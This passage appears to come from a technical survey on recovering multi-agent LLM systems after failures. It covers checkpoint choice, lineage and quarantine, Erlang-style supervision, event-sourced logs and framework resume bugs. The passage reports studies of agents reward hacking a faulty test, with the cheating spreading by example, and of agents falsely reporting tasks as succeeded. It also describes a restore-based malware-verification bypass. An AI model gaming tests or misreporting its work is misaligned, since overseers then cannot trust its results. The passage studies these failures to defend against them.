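Recovery software often returns to the newest saved state, which can be a mistake, as Zhang and Liu (2026) explain in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*. For example, an agent editing a document saves an approved version as checkpoint A. It then tries an edit and saves checkpoint B, but the edit fails a required check. If a later tool call crashes, returning to the newest checkpoint restores the failed edit instead of the approved version.

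If B is the set of saved states, the two choices are:

s = the newest state in B

ℓ = the newest state b in B for which Supported(b) is true.

Whether a state is supported depends on the failure, the evidence available when it happens, and the rules in force. An approval covers only the version that somebody checked, and it may expire. Even a supported state may have no safe next action. For example, if a tool call may already have changed an outside system, the harness should stop or request a review instead of repeating the call.

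Zhang and Liu tested the two rules on four scripted tasks in which the rules excluded the newest checkpoint. The rule of restoring the newest state led to the excluded checkpoint all four times, and the rule of restoring the newest supported state never did. The same happened in 20 paired trials in which a model wrote the documents and the software restored real files. Every run under both rules still ended with a valid result, because the later repair fixed the errors in the excluded version. A test that checks only the final document would therefore miss the bad choice of starting point.

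The experiments also give no evidence that the justified choice leads to better documents, since both rules produced equally good ones. The scores were perfect because the researchers supplied the rules for what counted as supported, and because the checks in the trials with real files were exact text comparisons on short documents.

Restoring any checkpoint took less work than starting over. When a task failed at its eighth step, a full restart took eight extra actions and a restore took one. In another 36 runs, the software had to decide whether to continue, and it correctly refused in the 24 where the evidence had expired or an unresolved outside effect ruled out every next action.

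For the invoice, suppose the harness saves the team's state when the PDF arrives, after the reader's summary and after the checker's approval. If the harness accepts any approved state, it would restart from the last one and send 9,400 to the payer again. It would go back to the arrival of the PDF if it instead required the amount to match the purchase order, because both later states fail that test. The evidence used to choose a recovery point has to be independent of the error, just as a check does.

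Going back that far still leaves one fault in place. The checker's brief was to compare the payment with the summary, and it had that brief before the invoice arrived, so no saved state of this team is free of faults. The same was true of the 56 runs where the plan, brief or stop rule was at fault. Someone has to correct the checker's brief before the team restarts.

### Tracing what came from the bad item

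Lineage is a record of which items an agent used to make each new item. The harness can keep this record because it builds every context and so has a list of what went in. Each summary, message or file gets an identifier, a version number and a list of its inputs. When an item turns out to be wrong, ordinary code follows the links forward and marks everything made from it, directly or indirectly, as unverified.

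Quarantine means the harness keeps unverified items out of new contexts and blocks any outside action that depends on them. An item leaves quarantine when a check against independent evidence clears it or an agent remakes it from sound inputs. Wang and colleagues propose storing each fact in an agent's memory with its source version, time, uncertainty and dependent conclusions, so that a change to the fact invalidates those conclusions. They have not tested this proposal, but recording the sources of stored facts was the most direct remedy in 20 of their 95 runs, more than any other control. Most of those 20 runs involved invented facts, which a ban on storing unsourced claims would have stopped.

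The table follows the invoice after a clerk finds that the purchase order gives the amount as 4,900. It adds a cash forecast that another agent made from the summary.

| Item | Made from | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| PDF of the invoice | Supplier's original | Stays in use, after a look at the scan |
| Reader's summary | PDF | A fresh reader replaces it |
| Proposed payment | Summary | Ordinary code makes it again from the new summary |
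| Checker's approval | Summary and proposed payment | Void |
| Payer's instruction to the bank | Proposed payment and approval | The harness holds it, or starts compensation if it has gone out |
| Cash forecast | Summary | Unverified until somebody recalculates it |

The agents belong on the list too. The reader, checker, payer and forecasting agent all have 9,400 in their contexts, and so does the orchestrator, which passed the summary on. Any of them could write the figure again, even after the files are corrected.

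Following links forward from the bad summary can miss related errors. If the reader's model has trouble with this supplier's layout, its summaries of the supplier's other invoices may also be wrong, even though none of them came from the bad summary. The search therefore also has to go back to the likely cause, then forward from there to the other outputs it could have affected.

Many teams keep no lineage, so the links have to come from the text of the run. Luo and colleagues give one rule that connects an agent's step to the latest assignment it received, and another that connects steps sharing a distinctive number, identifier or quotation, ignoring any that appear in more than about a quarter of the records. A search for 9,400 would connect the summary to the bank instruction, but it would miss an approval that read only "checked, no problems" or a step where an agent wrote "just under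 ten thousand". The assignment rule could catch the approval, since the orchestrator asked for it.

Recorded lineage marks too much as suspect, because the harness cannot determine which parts of a context affected the model's output. Once the orchestrator has read the bad summary, everything it writes afterwards is marked, including assignments for other suppliers. Ordinary code can quickly clear some of these by comparing each amount with its purchase order. It makes sense to mark widely where checks are quick or the next action is a payment, and to accept narrower marking for internal drafts.

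### Cheating that spreads by example

An agent can also pick up another agent's way of working without using any of its results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test, and an agent could report that the task was impossible. In team conditions, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, which in most experiments labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

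Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In live teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then planted the records so that only the number of accepted cheats varied. For the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was high, probably because these agents had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that statement alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat.

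Correcting the record afterwards helped only partly. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated anyway. It is unclear how much of that 34% came from seeing the rejected cheat, because the same model cheated in 6% to 44% of cases when the record was empty, depending on its instructions.

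In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would have found no link between the cheats. A lineage record would have shown a link only if it listed what each agent had read as well as what it had reused. A harness that detects a cheat should therefore treat every agent that saw the cheat as affected.

Replacing those agents seems to help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not pass through the notes.

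Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been recorded as accepted. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning. Quarantine is therefore likely to work best if it starts before a suspect item has passed any check.

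Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work. They also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record, instead of only labelling it, would stop the spread.

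## Restarting only the affected part of the team

Tracing the 9,400 forward gives the company a list of agents that have seen the wrong amount. Restarting the whole team is simple but throws away correct work. If the company restarts only the reader, the checker and payer will keep using the wrong amount. The standard way of choosing what to restart comes from telephone exchanges.

### Supervision trees

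In 1981 the telecoms company Ericsson began looking for better ways to program telephone systems, which led to the programming language Erlang and its OTP libraries. Armstrong (2003), in *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, assumes that large programs will contain errors however carefully people test them, and asks how to keep the system working anyway.

An Erlang program consists of many small processes. Each has its own memory, and they interact only by sending messages, so a crash in one can't corrupt another's data. Worker processes do the job, and supervisor processes start, monitor, stop and restart them. A supervisor can also supervise other supervisors, which forms a supervision tree.

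Armstrong's advice for workers is "let it crash", meaning that a worker should stop as soon as it meets a situation its specification doesn't cover. Suppose a program translates instructions into numeric codes, and its specification gives codes only for "load" and "store". If the instruction "jump" arrives, the specification gives no correct output, and guessing one would hide the problem. Stopping produces an accurate error report and lets the supervisor start a fresh copy from a known state.

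Armstrong gives several reasons for leaving the repair to another process. The worker's code stays simple because it contains no recovery logic. The recovery code is usually general enough to use in many applications. And the supervisor can run on a different computer, so it can respond even when the worker's whole computer fails.

### Restart strategies and limits

Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour*, the official guide, describes three main strategies:

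- One-for-one restarts only the process that stopped. This is the default.
- Rest-for-one restarts that process and every process that started after it.
- One-for-all restarts every process under the same supervisor.

Rest-for-one relies on start order as a rough guide to dependency. It works if programmers list each process after the ones it needs.

A restart won't help for long if the cause is still there, so each supervisor has a limit of N restarts in T seconds. The defaults are N = 1 and T = 5, so a second restart within five seconds exceeds the limit. A supervisor that exceeds its limit stops all its workers and then itself, and the supervisor above it either restarts it or stops too. Limits on different levels multiply, so if two levels each allow ten restarts, a worker that keeps crashing will restart 100 times before the whole application stops.

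These defaults would not work for most agents. Suppose the invoice reader takes 30 seconds to produce a summary, and the summary fails a check every time. The reader can never restart twice within five seconds, so it would never reach the limit. It would keep misreading the invoice indefinitely, adding charges for model calls each time. A harness for agents should also count restarts per task, for example allowing three for one invoice. Zhu's design also has an (N, T) limit, with N = 3 only as a prototype setting.

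### A scoped restart, step by step

The sequence below combines OTP's rules with Zhu's design for agents. Neither source tests it as a whole.

1. Stop the worker. The harness sends no more model requests for the reader. If a tool call is already running, the harness lets it finish or cancels it, according to a rule set in advance. OTP's default is to ask a worker to shut down, wait five seconds and then force it to stop.
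2. Revoke its permissions. The harness cancels the reader's lease, so a late reply from the old model call can't change anything. Each new instance also needs its own number. Uwejan and Dogdu (2026), in *Supervision Without Blocking*, searched for bugs in software that copies OTP's supervisors, and found one in which a late report about an old worker marked its healthy replacement as stopped.
3. Choose the scope. Ordinary code uses the lineage record to list every agent whose context contains the bad summary. The harness stops those agents as well, beginning with the payer, which can do the most damage.
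4. Build new contexts from accepted records and outside evidence of the error, here the PDF and the purchase order.
5. Narrow the task. The new reader's brief might ask only for the amount and where it appears on the page, and its lease might cover only that PDF. The checker gets a corrected brief that includes the purchase order.
6. Start the reader. The checker and payer have to wait for its output.
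7. Check the output. Ordinary code compares the new amount with the purchase order. If they match, the harness starts the checker, and later the payer.
8. Count the restart. The harness logs it and passes the problem upward if the task has reached its limit.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Uwejan and Dogdu also found that if someone asked to stop a worker just as it crashed, the software could record the crash as a deliberate stop. The crash then didn't count towards the limit, so a worker that kept crashing could go on restarting.

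### Which agents lose work

Suppose the company's agents started in this order: orchestrator, reader, checker, payer, forecasting agent, email agent. The email agent answers suppliers' questions and has never seen this invoice. The table shows what happens if the harness treats the reader as the failed worker.

| Strategy | Agents that restart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-for-one | Reader | Only the reader loses work, but the other agents still have 9,400 and the approval still stands |
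| Rest-for-one, by start order | Reader, checker, payer, forecasting agent, email agent | The email agent loses its work for no reason, and the orchestrator still has 9,400 |
| Restart by recorded dependency | Orchestrator, reader, checker, payer, forecasting agent | The email agent carries on, and no agent has 9,400 in its context |
| One-for-all | All six | No agent has 9,400 in its context, but the email agent loses its work |

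Restarting only the reader (one-for-one) is wrong here because its summary has already reached other agents. It would be right if the reader's model call had timed out before the reader wrote anything. Zhu therefore chooses the scope by dependency, using one-for-one for an isolated worker, rest-for-one for everything made from its output, and one-for-all only when the agents share state that can't be separated.

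Rest-for-one handles the orchestrator poorly because it treats agents that started earlier as independent of later ones. The orchestrator starts before the reader but depends on the results the reader sends back. Restarting the orchestrator means rebuilding context that covers the whole team's work. If the orchestrator is an ordinary program that stores summaries without interpreting them, correcting the stored record is enough.

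A restart also discards everything else in the agent's context. If the payer was handling twenty other invoices, it loses its place in all of them. Using a separate payer for each invoice would avoid this. OpenAI's Symphony, which runs coding agents from a project board, assigns an agent to every open task. According to InfoQ (2026), Symphony's reference version uses Elixir, a language that runs on Erlang's virtual machine, because of Elixir's tools for supervising processes.

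Some evidence suggests that a narrow scope saves work. *REVISE* (2026) tested a related problem, in which a user changes the instructions while agents are working. Redoing only the affected steps took 40.6% to 56.0% fewer model calls than starting over, and 31.3% to 43.6% fewer than redoing everything after the earliest conflict. The tests used one fairly small model, Qwen3-14B. When the records of where data came from are incomplete, the system redoes more steps and, if necessary, restarts everything.

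A restart can also cover too few steps. *DART* (2026) examined cases in which later steps had already committed to a failed step's output. Restoring only the failed step gave wrong results, while rerunning the whole task worked but repeated far more work. The paper's method, which checks whether a local restore is still valid given the later work, recovered every case. The researchers chose cases where this problem arises, so the results don't show how common it is.

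Dependencies are also hard to list completely. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that when agents read or write shared data or act on outside systems, they create dependencies that are not in the plan. The survey points to a database method called Delete and Rederive, which first removes everything that might depend on a changed fact and then restores whatever still has support. A harness could similarly pause every agent that might be affected, then restart only those whose contexts contain the bad item. A pause delays agents but doesn't discard their work, so it can cover more agents than a restart.

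A repair sometimes has to go back further than the failed step because the plan or brief was at fault, as in many of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined. *Atomic Task Graph* (2026) traces a failed step back to the part of the plan that introduced the error. The system can then replace a tool, add a missing step or correct a dependency. It keeps the repaired part's inputs and outputs the same so that the rest of the plan still works with it.

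### What four projects built and measured

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) reports the longest trial, of a system that runs each agent as a supervised process on Erlang's virtual machine. In a 23-day deployment, with 19 days of operation, supervision handled 714 model timeouts and several agent crashes without manual intervention. A stuck model call in one agent did not delay the others.

This is useful evidence that supervision can keep a team of agents running, but it comes from one installation with one user, and Brady did not compare it with a simpler system that only retries failed calls. A timeout is also among the easiest faults to handle, because the harness can detect it with a clock. A restart can also lose anything the system hasn't saved. Early in the deployment, a day's detailed activity records went missing, and the agent concluded that the system had probably kept them only in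 memory.

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) applies supervision to programs that run for months in homes and factories. A user describes a task in ordinary language, such as counting the people a camera sees, and a language model writes a Python program to do it. If the program crashes, the supervisor restarts only that program, with its saved state. Restarting can't fix a bug in the code, so after repeated errors the system sends the code and the error message to the model for repair. If the code doesn't compile, the system tells the user instead of restarting it.

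Wactorz never stops trying to restart a crashed program. After repeated crashes, the delay before each restart grows to minutes and then up to an hour. Kasnesis and colleagues reason that most outages end, and that a program that had stopped for good would stay down until somebody noticed. Restarting indefinitely makes sense for a camera counter waiting for its network to come back, but the invoice reader could repeat the same misreading every hour.

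The published test of Wactorz is a single demonstration that took less than four minutes, so it can't have tested the hour-long delays. The user asked for a counter that would divide by zero when it reached ten. The program failed three times in four seconds, the model rewrote it, and the count continued from ten. But the new version left out the division the user had asked for. According to the paper, a repair gets a program running again but doesn't restore what the user intended. The paper gives no success rates for repairs.

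*Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process that can replace itself with a fresh copy. The copy starts with an empty context but keeps the process number, the task, and any notes the agent saved beforehand. It also keeps the connection to the input, so it can continue reading where the original stopped.

Ke tested this on a search through long conversations. On an input of 178,000 tokens, the agent renewed itself nine times. Agents that loaded the whole text at once failed on five of eight samples, while those that read it in pieces and renewed themselves succeeded on all eight. Ke presents this as a demonstration, not a benchmark. Since the successful agents did both, reading in pieces may account for some or all of the gain.

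Quine's renewal is also voluntary, and the agent chooses what to pass on. This solves a full context, but an agent that wrongly believes the amount is 9,400 could save that figure in its notes and pass it to its replacement. Recovering from a false belief requires something other than the agent to choose what the new context contains.

Zhu's design does this by separating the roles. A monitoring agent can report a fault with evidence but can't order the repair. A reviewing agent decides whether to approve the repair, and ordinary code then rebuilds the team's state and issues narrower permissions. This is the most complete of the four designs, but Zhu reports no measured recovery rates or times.

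### Agents that are wrong without crashing

An OTP supervisor reacts only when a process stops, so it misses an agent that finishes normally with a wrong result. In Springdrift, the main agent reviewed five tasks it had given to a coding agent and found that four had come back marked "succeeded" even though the coding agent had only described the code it would run. Springdrift adds a warning to results when a tool has returned errors, but an agent that never calls a tool doesn't trigger that warning.

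Armstrong addressed a similar problem by turning requirements into runtime checks and crashing if one fails. For instance, a function can stop with an error if it exceeds its time limit. A harness could likewise reject a coding task if the log contains no code execution, or stop the payer if the amount differs from the purchase order. These checks turn a wrong result into a failure that a supervisor can handle, but somebody first has to write a check that catches the error, which is much easier for an invoice than for a research summary.

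### Isolation between agents

Erlang's processes can't access each other's memory, but agents can affect one another through any text they share. Springdrift's agents were isolated processes, yet when the coding agent used a tool to ask a human a question, the question entered the main agent's input as if the operator had typed it. Brady replaced the tool with structured return values. Shared notes that still give the amount as 9,400 could similarly mislead a restarted reader that loads them.

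Some agent systems don't even run their programs in separate processes. By default, all the programs on a Wactorz machine run in one process with the same privileges. Kasnesis and colleagues recommend moving model-written code to a separate container or machine if it needs isolation.

A supervisor may also be unable to force a task to stop. Erlang's virtual machine can interrupt a process at almost any time, but many other systems use cooperative scheduling, in which a task runs until it reaches a point where it hands over control. Uwejan and Dogdu conclude that no supervisor in such a system can force a stop on a task that never reaches one of these points. Wactorz uses Python's asyncio, which schedules tasks this way. Quine runs each agent in its own operating-system process, which gives the harness a stronger way to stop an agent because the operating system can end the process from outside.

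### The same model may repeat the mistake

Restarting works well for faults that depend on an unusual combination of timing and state, because the combination probably won't occur again, but it works badly for faults in the program itself. In a mailing-list message announcing the thesis, Armstrong warned that running a second copy of faulty software only gives you two programs that fail for the same reason.

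A restarted agent is in between. It has a new context but the same weights, so a reader that struggles with this supplier's layout will probably still struggle after a restart.

The same risk applies if the supervisor is an agent. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) describes a system in which simple rules flag errors, repetition and overlong tool results, and a language model then decides what to do. It can let the worker continue, give it a hint, rewrite the result the worker is about to read, or call another agent to verify it. If this supervisor had already seen the wrong amount, 9,400, in the team's history, it might "correct" a new reading of 4,900 back to 9,400.

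*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes another system in which the agent doing the work and the one checking it use the same base model. Zhu acknowledges that agents on the same model can share blind spots even if their contexts are separate, and suggests using different model families or ordinary code for important work. An OTP supervisor avoids the problem because it doesn't judge the content of the work. For agents, it is sensible to let a model report suspected errors while ordinary code carries out the restart and enforces the limit.

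### Changing the model, tools or task

If the cause of the old agent's failure is still present, the new agent needs to differ in some way. Armstrong's method is to try a simpler task after each failure, aiming to protect the system when it can no longer provide full service. Mraz, Bangui and colleagues (2023) propose in *Adopting the Actor Model for Antifragile Serverless Architectures* that a supervisor could also go back to an earlier working version of a component or start a less error-prone substitute, though they had not yet tested the idea.

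For the invoice, the harness might first ask a new reader for only the amount. If that failed, it could try a model from another family, then conventional text-recognition software, and finally a clerk. The order should depend on the fault, because rewriting may be enough to fix a vague brief.

The evidence for these changes is limited. Brady reports that after the coding agent's failures, the main agent wrote more precise instructions and the next attempt succeeded, but this is a single case based on the agent's own account. Letta's recovery rankings suggest that the model with the highest general score may not be the best replacement. None of the four projects compared restarting the same model with switching to another under otherwise equal conditions.

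Any change can also lose part of what the user wanted, as the Wactorz repair did when it removed the division. The test for accepting the result should therefore stay the same when the model, tools or task change. A new reader may have a much smaller task than the old one, but the payment still has to match the purchase order.

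## Rebuilding state from records

The agents that replace the reader and the checker need the invoice's current status. The old agents' contexts are a poor source because they contain the wrong amount and may disappear in a crash. A harness can instead rebuild the team's state from records it keeps outside the agents.

### State as a function of the log

Data systems have long rebuilt state by replaying a log of every change to it, a method called event sourcing. *ESAA* (2026) applies this method to coding agents.

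Let S₀ be the empty state before anything happens, and eₙ the nth event in the log. A fixed rule δ gives the state after each event:

Sₙ = δ(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ).

To rebuild the state after event c, the harness starts from S₀ and applies the rule to events 1 to c in order. The rule has to be deterministic, meaning that the same log always gives the same state, so it can't read the clock or call a model. A short log for the invoice might look like this:

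| Event | What the harness records | State after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The PDF arrives, with its file name and hash | Invoice received, no amount |
| 2 | The orchestrator assigns the invoice to the reader | Reading in progress |
| 3 | The reader's model returns the amount 9,400 | 9,400, unchecked |
| 4 | The checker's model approves | 9,400, approved |
| 5 | The harness prepares the payment request | Payment requested, outcome unknown |
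| 6 | The bank confirms | 9,400 paid |

If the harness crashes after event 4, it can read the log to recover the state in which the invoice is approved but no payment has been requested. It can also stop at event 2 to recover the state before the reader's mistake.

The harness has to write to the log before it acts. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that stores each record before any action the record authorises leaves the process. Only one component of that harness can append to the log, so two parts can't write conflicting histories. Because the record is written first, event 5 is in the log before the bank receives anything. If the crash comes between events 5 and 6, the rebuilt state is "payment requested, outcome unknown", and the harness should query the bank for the outcome before sending anything else. If the harness acted first, the log might end at event 4 even though the bank had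 made the payment.

### Recording what models and tools return

The log must contain the output of every model and tool. A harness that saves only its instructions has to query the models again after a crash, and they may return different outputs. If each of ten decisions independently matched the original 90% of the time, all ten would match only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). In practice, one different decision also changes what later agents read, which makes further differences more likely.

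A fixed random seed doesn't solve this. *SenWorld* (2026) describes a simulator whose seed controls the simulator's own random choices, but not the language model's version, sampling or service behaviour. A harness also can't regenerate an agent's context from the task alone, because much of that context is earlier model output. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of an agent that crashes after weighing several edits but before writing any. Its replacement has to redo the reasoning unless the harness saved the model's replies.

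*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that stores each model reply under a hash of the whole request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. During replay, a request with the same hash gets the stored reply instead of triggering a new model call. ActiveGraph also has a strict mode, which reruns the code, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. This catches code that depends on something outside the log, such as the current time.

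ActiveGraph's sample run researches three companies for an investor and produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Repeated runs give identical logs, but they use replies that come with the software, so they test only the surrounding code. If live models gave the same reply to each call 99% of the time, all 103 replies would match only about 36% of the time.

### Snapshots and durable execution

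A system can recover by loading a checkpoint, also called a snapshot, which is a saved copy of its state. With durable execution, the system saves the result of each completed step. To recover, it reruns the program from the start, using the saved results instead of repeating completed steps.

Suppose the payer has to look up the supplier's bank account, send the payment and record it in the company's books. The machine fails after the payment is sent but before the payer records it.

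The latest snapshot may date from before the payer started. LangGraph, an agent framework from LangChain, divides a workflow into nodes and saves state between them. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a resumed run restarts from the beginning of the node where it stopped. If the payer is one node, all three operations run again and the supplier may get a second payment. Developers can avoid this by wrapping each operation in a "task", whose result LangGraph saves separately.

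How much work a crash destroys also depends on when the framework saves. LangGraph's "sync" mode saves a checkpoint before the next step starts. The "async" mode saves it while the next step runs, so a crash may lose that checkpoint. The "exit" mode saves only when the run ends or pauses, so it can't recover from a crash partway through.

Amazon's durable functions use durable execution. AWS's *Determinism during replay* explains that the program starts from the top after every interruption. The account lookup and the payment return their saved results, and the program continues with the accounting entry.

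Replay works only if the program takes the same path again. Vanlightly (2025) separates the code that decides what happens next, which must be deterministic, from operations with outside effects, which must be safe to repeat. For example, a program that reads the clock to choose between morning and afternoon work will take the wrong branch if it crashes in the morning and recovers after lunch. Reading the clock inside a recorded step fixes this, because replay then returns the original time. Model calls should be recorded in the same way, because the model's reply determines the next action.

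Replay can also lose information that a step doesn't return as its result. For example, a step might save an item and add the receipt number to a list elsewhere in the program. This works on the first run, but on replay the program skips the step's code, so the list stays empty.

Even with durable execution, a payment still needs an idempotency key. If the machine fails after the bank accepts the payment but before the harness saves the reply, the step has no saved result and runs again.

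Companies that sell durable execution argue that agents need more than snapshots. van Dongen (2026) makes this case for Restate, one such company, in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*. One argument uses a tool with three operations, much like the payer. The other is that a checkpointing library stops when its process crashes, so something else has to detect the crash and restart the run. Both arguments are sound within limits, but the post comes from an interested party, contains no measurements and doesn't mention LangGraph's tasks.

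### Three recovery boundaries

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents, and found three common recovery boundaries.

| Boundary | Examples | What a restore brings back | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | LangGraph, CrewAI | Messages, task progress, intermediate results | Files, running programs, outside services |
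| Workspace files | Hermes, Cline | Project files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Running programs, installed software, other files, outside services |
| Whole sandbox | E2B | Files, memory and running programs | Outside services |

Some systems fall between the categories in the table. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), saves the agent's messages, the event history and selected folders from the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run programs without affecting the rest of the machine. Inspect doesn't save running programs, and UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* leaves the agent to handle their loss.

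Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, tested how well an agent recovers from a crash when only part of its state is restored. They took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had already solved and caused one crash at a random point in each. In one test, they replayed the agent's recorded actions after the crash. Restoring only the conversation gave a correct result in 6% of tasks, and restoring the files as well raised this to 48%. Starting from scratch solved every task but took 1.81 times as long as a run without a crash.

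When a live model replaced the recorded actions, the figures were 28% with the conversation alone and 34% with the files as well. The model could sometimes repair what was missing, which helped most when it had only the conversation. When it also had the files, it did worse than the recorded actions, and Wu, Chang and colleagues suggest that its repair attempts sometimes disturbed the run further.

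Saving the whole sandbox avoids these losses but can be slow. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, saving everything after every turn made runs take up to 3.78 times as long. A system called Crab tracks what each turn changes in files and running programs and saves only the changes that matter for recovery, mostly while the model is producing its next reply. More than 75% of turns left nothing to save. In its developers' tests, Crab recovered every task correctly and took at most 1.9% longer than a run without a crash.

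A narrower boundary can be enough if the harness restricts what agents do. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that discards a sandbox and rebuilds it from saved files only if each action ran as a new program that has fully stopped, and every change that later actions need is in designated folders. If an action leaves a server running for later use, the system keeps the sandbox.

Rebuilding by repeating earlier actions also takes time. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports a restore of this kind that took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent repeating actions. Two systems that restored a whole virtual machine took 0.4 and 0.6 seconds.

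Restoring only part of the state can create a combination that never existed. Wu, Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. If a restore brings back the old files but keeps the scan result, the agent may release the malware as verified software. They demonstrated an attack that bypassed malware verification in Hermes, which restores project files but rolls back only the latest turn of the conversation.

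The invoice team would have the same problem if it restored an older version of the invoice and kept the approval for a newer one. A harness should therefore check the restored state before any agent acts on it. In the *SecondChance* (2026) tests, the software checks items such as recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes, and the model can act only after the checks pass.

### Testing what five frameworks do on resume

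Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, sets out six properties that a framework should have when it resumes a run. In plain words:

- Recovery continues from the last recorded point, in the state recorded there.
- Each outside effect happens at most once, unless someone deliberately starts a new branch.
- If someone branches from an approval with a different answer, the new branch follows the new answer.
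- The framework refuses to save state in an invalid form.
- An approval can be used only once, and delivering it again has no effect.
- The same records always lead to the same decision about what to repeat.

Khan tested five frameworks, using versions that were current in July 2026. The main tests used short scripted programs instead of language models, and Khan counted outside effects independently of the frameworks' own records.

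| Framework | What happened to completed work |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran again after a crash, but not after a pause for approval |
| CrewAI | Ran again after a restore from a checkpoint |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Ran again with one method of waiting for a person, as its documentation warns, but not with another |
| pydantic-graph | Did not run again, because the framework could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
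| AutoGen AgentChat | Did not run again after a restore |

According to CrewAI's documentation, a resumed run does not repeat completed work. In Khan's test, a completed operation ran twice, but CrewAI's counter still ended at the correct total because the restore had rebuilt it from its starting value. If the operation had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while CrewAI's records looked correct.

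Whether LangGraph reruns completed nodes depends on the kind of failure. LangChain states in its documentation that when one node fails, the others that succeeded at the same step won't run again. This was true when Khan caused an ordinary program error. But when Khan killed the whole process, the completed nodes ran again, even though their results were in the database. Khan counts this as a broken promise, but the documentation describes a failed node, so LangChain may not have meant it to cover a killed process.

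The most serious failure was that LangGraph could repeat an action a human had approved only once. Khan paused a run for approval, then had several processes deliver the same approval simultaneously. The action happened twice in all ten trials with two processes and 16 times in all ten trials with 16. LangGraph doesn't reliably mark an approval as used until the approved step finishes, so a slow step leaves more time for duplicates. A company could hit this problem if one click on "approve" reached two servers.

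Khan's repair requires each process to claim the approval in the shared database before it runs the approved step. The database accepts only one claim, and any other process stops with an error. The action happened once per trial in all ten trials on each of two databases. An earlier version of the repair checked for duplicates when a process saved the approval, but by then the action had already happened.

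The repair is part of the REMIT package, which leaves it off by default. LangGraph uses the same request to inspect a paused run and to resume it, so inspecting the run would use up the approval unless the caller marked the request as an inspection.

Khan also ran a similar workflow on DBOS, a durable-execution system, and it passed every test, which gives the vendors' argument some independent support. However, DBOS took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long to respond to an approval. The study covers particular versions and doesn't estimate how often these failures happen in real use.

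### Replaying to restore, branching to change course

Exact replay restores mistakes along with everything else. Replaying the invoice's log through event 4 always gives an approved amount of 9,400. That is the right result after a power cut, but it doesn't help once a clerk has found the mistake.

To recover from a wrong belief, the harness has to branch. It keeps the log up to a point before the fault, changes an input if the same conditions would cause the fault again, and lets the agents run live from there. For the invoice, the new branch could keep only event 1, then add the purchase order and a corrected brief for the checker. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced suggest that restoring an earlier state without changing anything else is often not enough.

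Stored replies can undo the benefit of cutting the log. By default, ActiveGraph reuses a stored reply whenever a request exactly matches an earlier one. If the new reader sent the same request as the old one, a harness that worked this way could return 9,400 without calling the model. Adding the purchase order avoids this by changing the request. If the request stays the same, the harness should exclude the bad reply from its store.

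Branching saves work because the earlier steps don't have to run again. Nakajima gives the example of changing one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run. The new branch reuses the first 149 steps and makes new model calls only from step 150 onward. The original log stays intact, so people can compare the two versions.

Developers can use the same method to test a fix. *AgentSPEX* (2026) describes a harness that loads some steps from an old run and continues live with a changed instruction. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, explains in *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026) that a harness can also start several branches from one clean state and keep the best result.

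Frameworks use "replay" to mean different things. In LangChain's *use time travel*, it means rerunning everything after a checkpoint, including model calls, which may give different results. A "fork" in LangGraph changes the saved state before continuing.

A framework also has to distinguish a retry from the start of a new branch when a request is repeated. Khan proves that no framework can always handle both correctly if the two requests look identical. In LangGraph, Khan answered the same approval request first with "yes" and then, from the same checkpoint, with "no". The second run still used the "yes". When Khan repeated the test with live Claude models, this happened in all 80 trials. A payment could therefore go ahead even after a manager went back to reject it.

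*ACRFence* (2026) proposes comparing each tool call after a restore with the recorded one. If the two mean the same thing, the agent gets the recorded result. If they differ in something important, such as the amount or the recipient, the system blocks the new call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch. For example, a payment of 4,900 after the restore couldn't go out as a retry of the recorded payment of 9,400. However, a language model makes the comparison and could misjudge a case.

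### Keeping the records usable

Replay takes longer as the log grows. ActiveGraph would process a log of a million events from the beginning. A common remedy is for the harness to save a snapshot of the state, Sₖ, from time to time and, when rebuilding, apply only the events after k.

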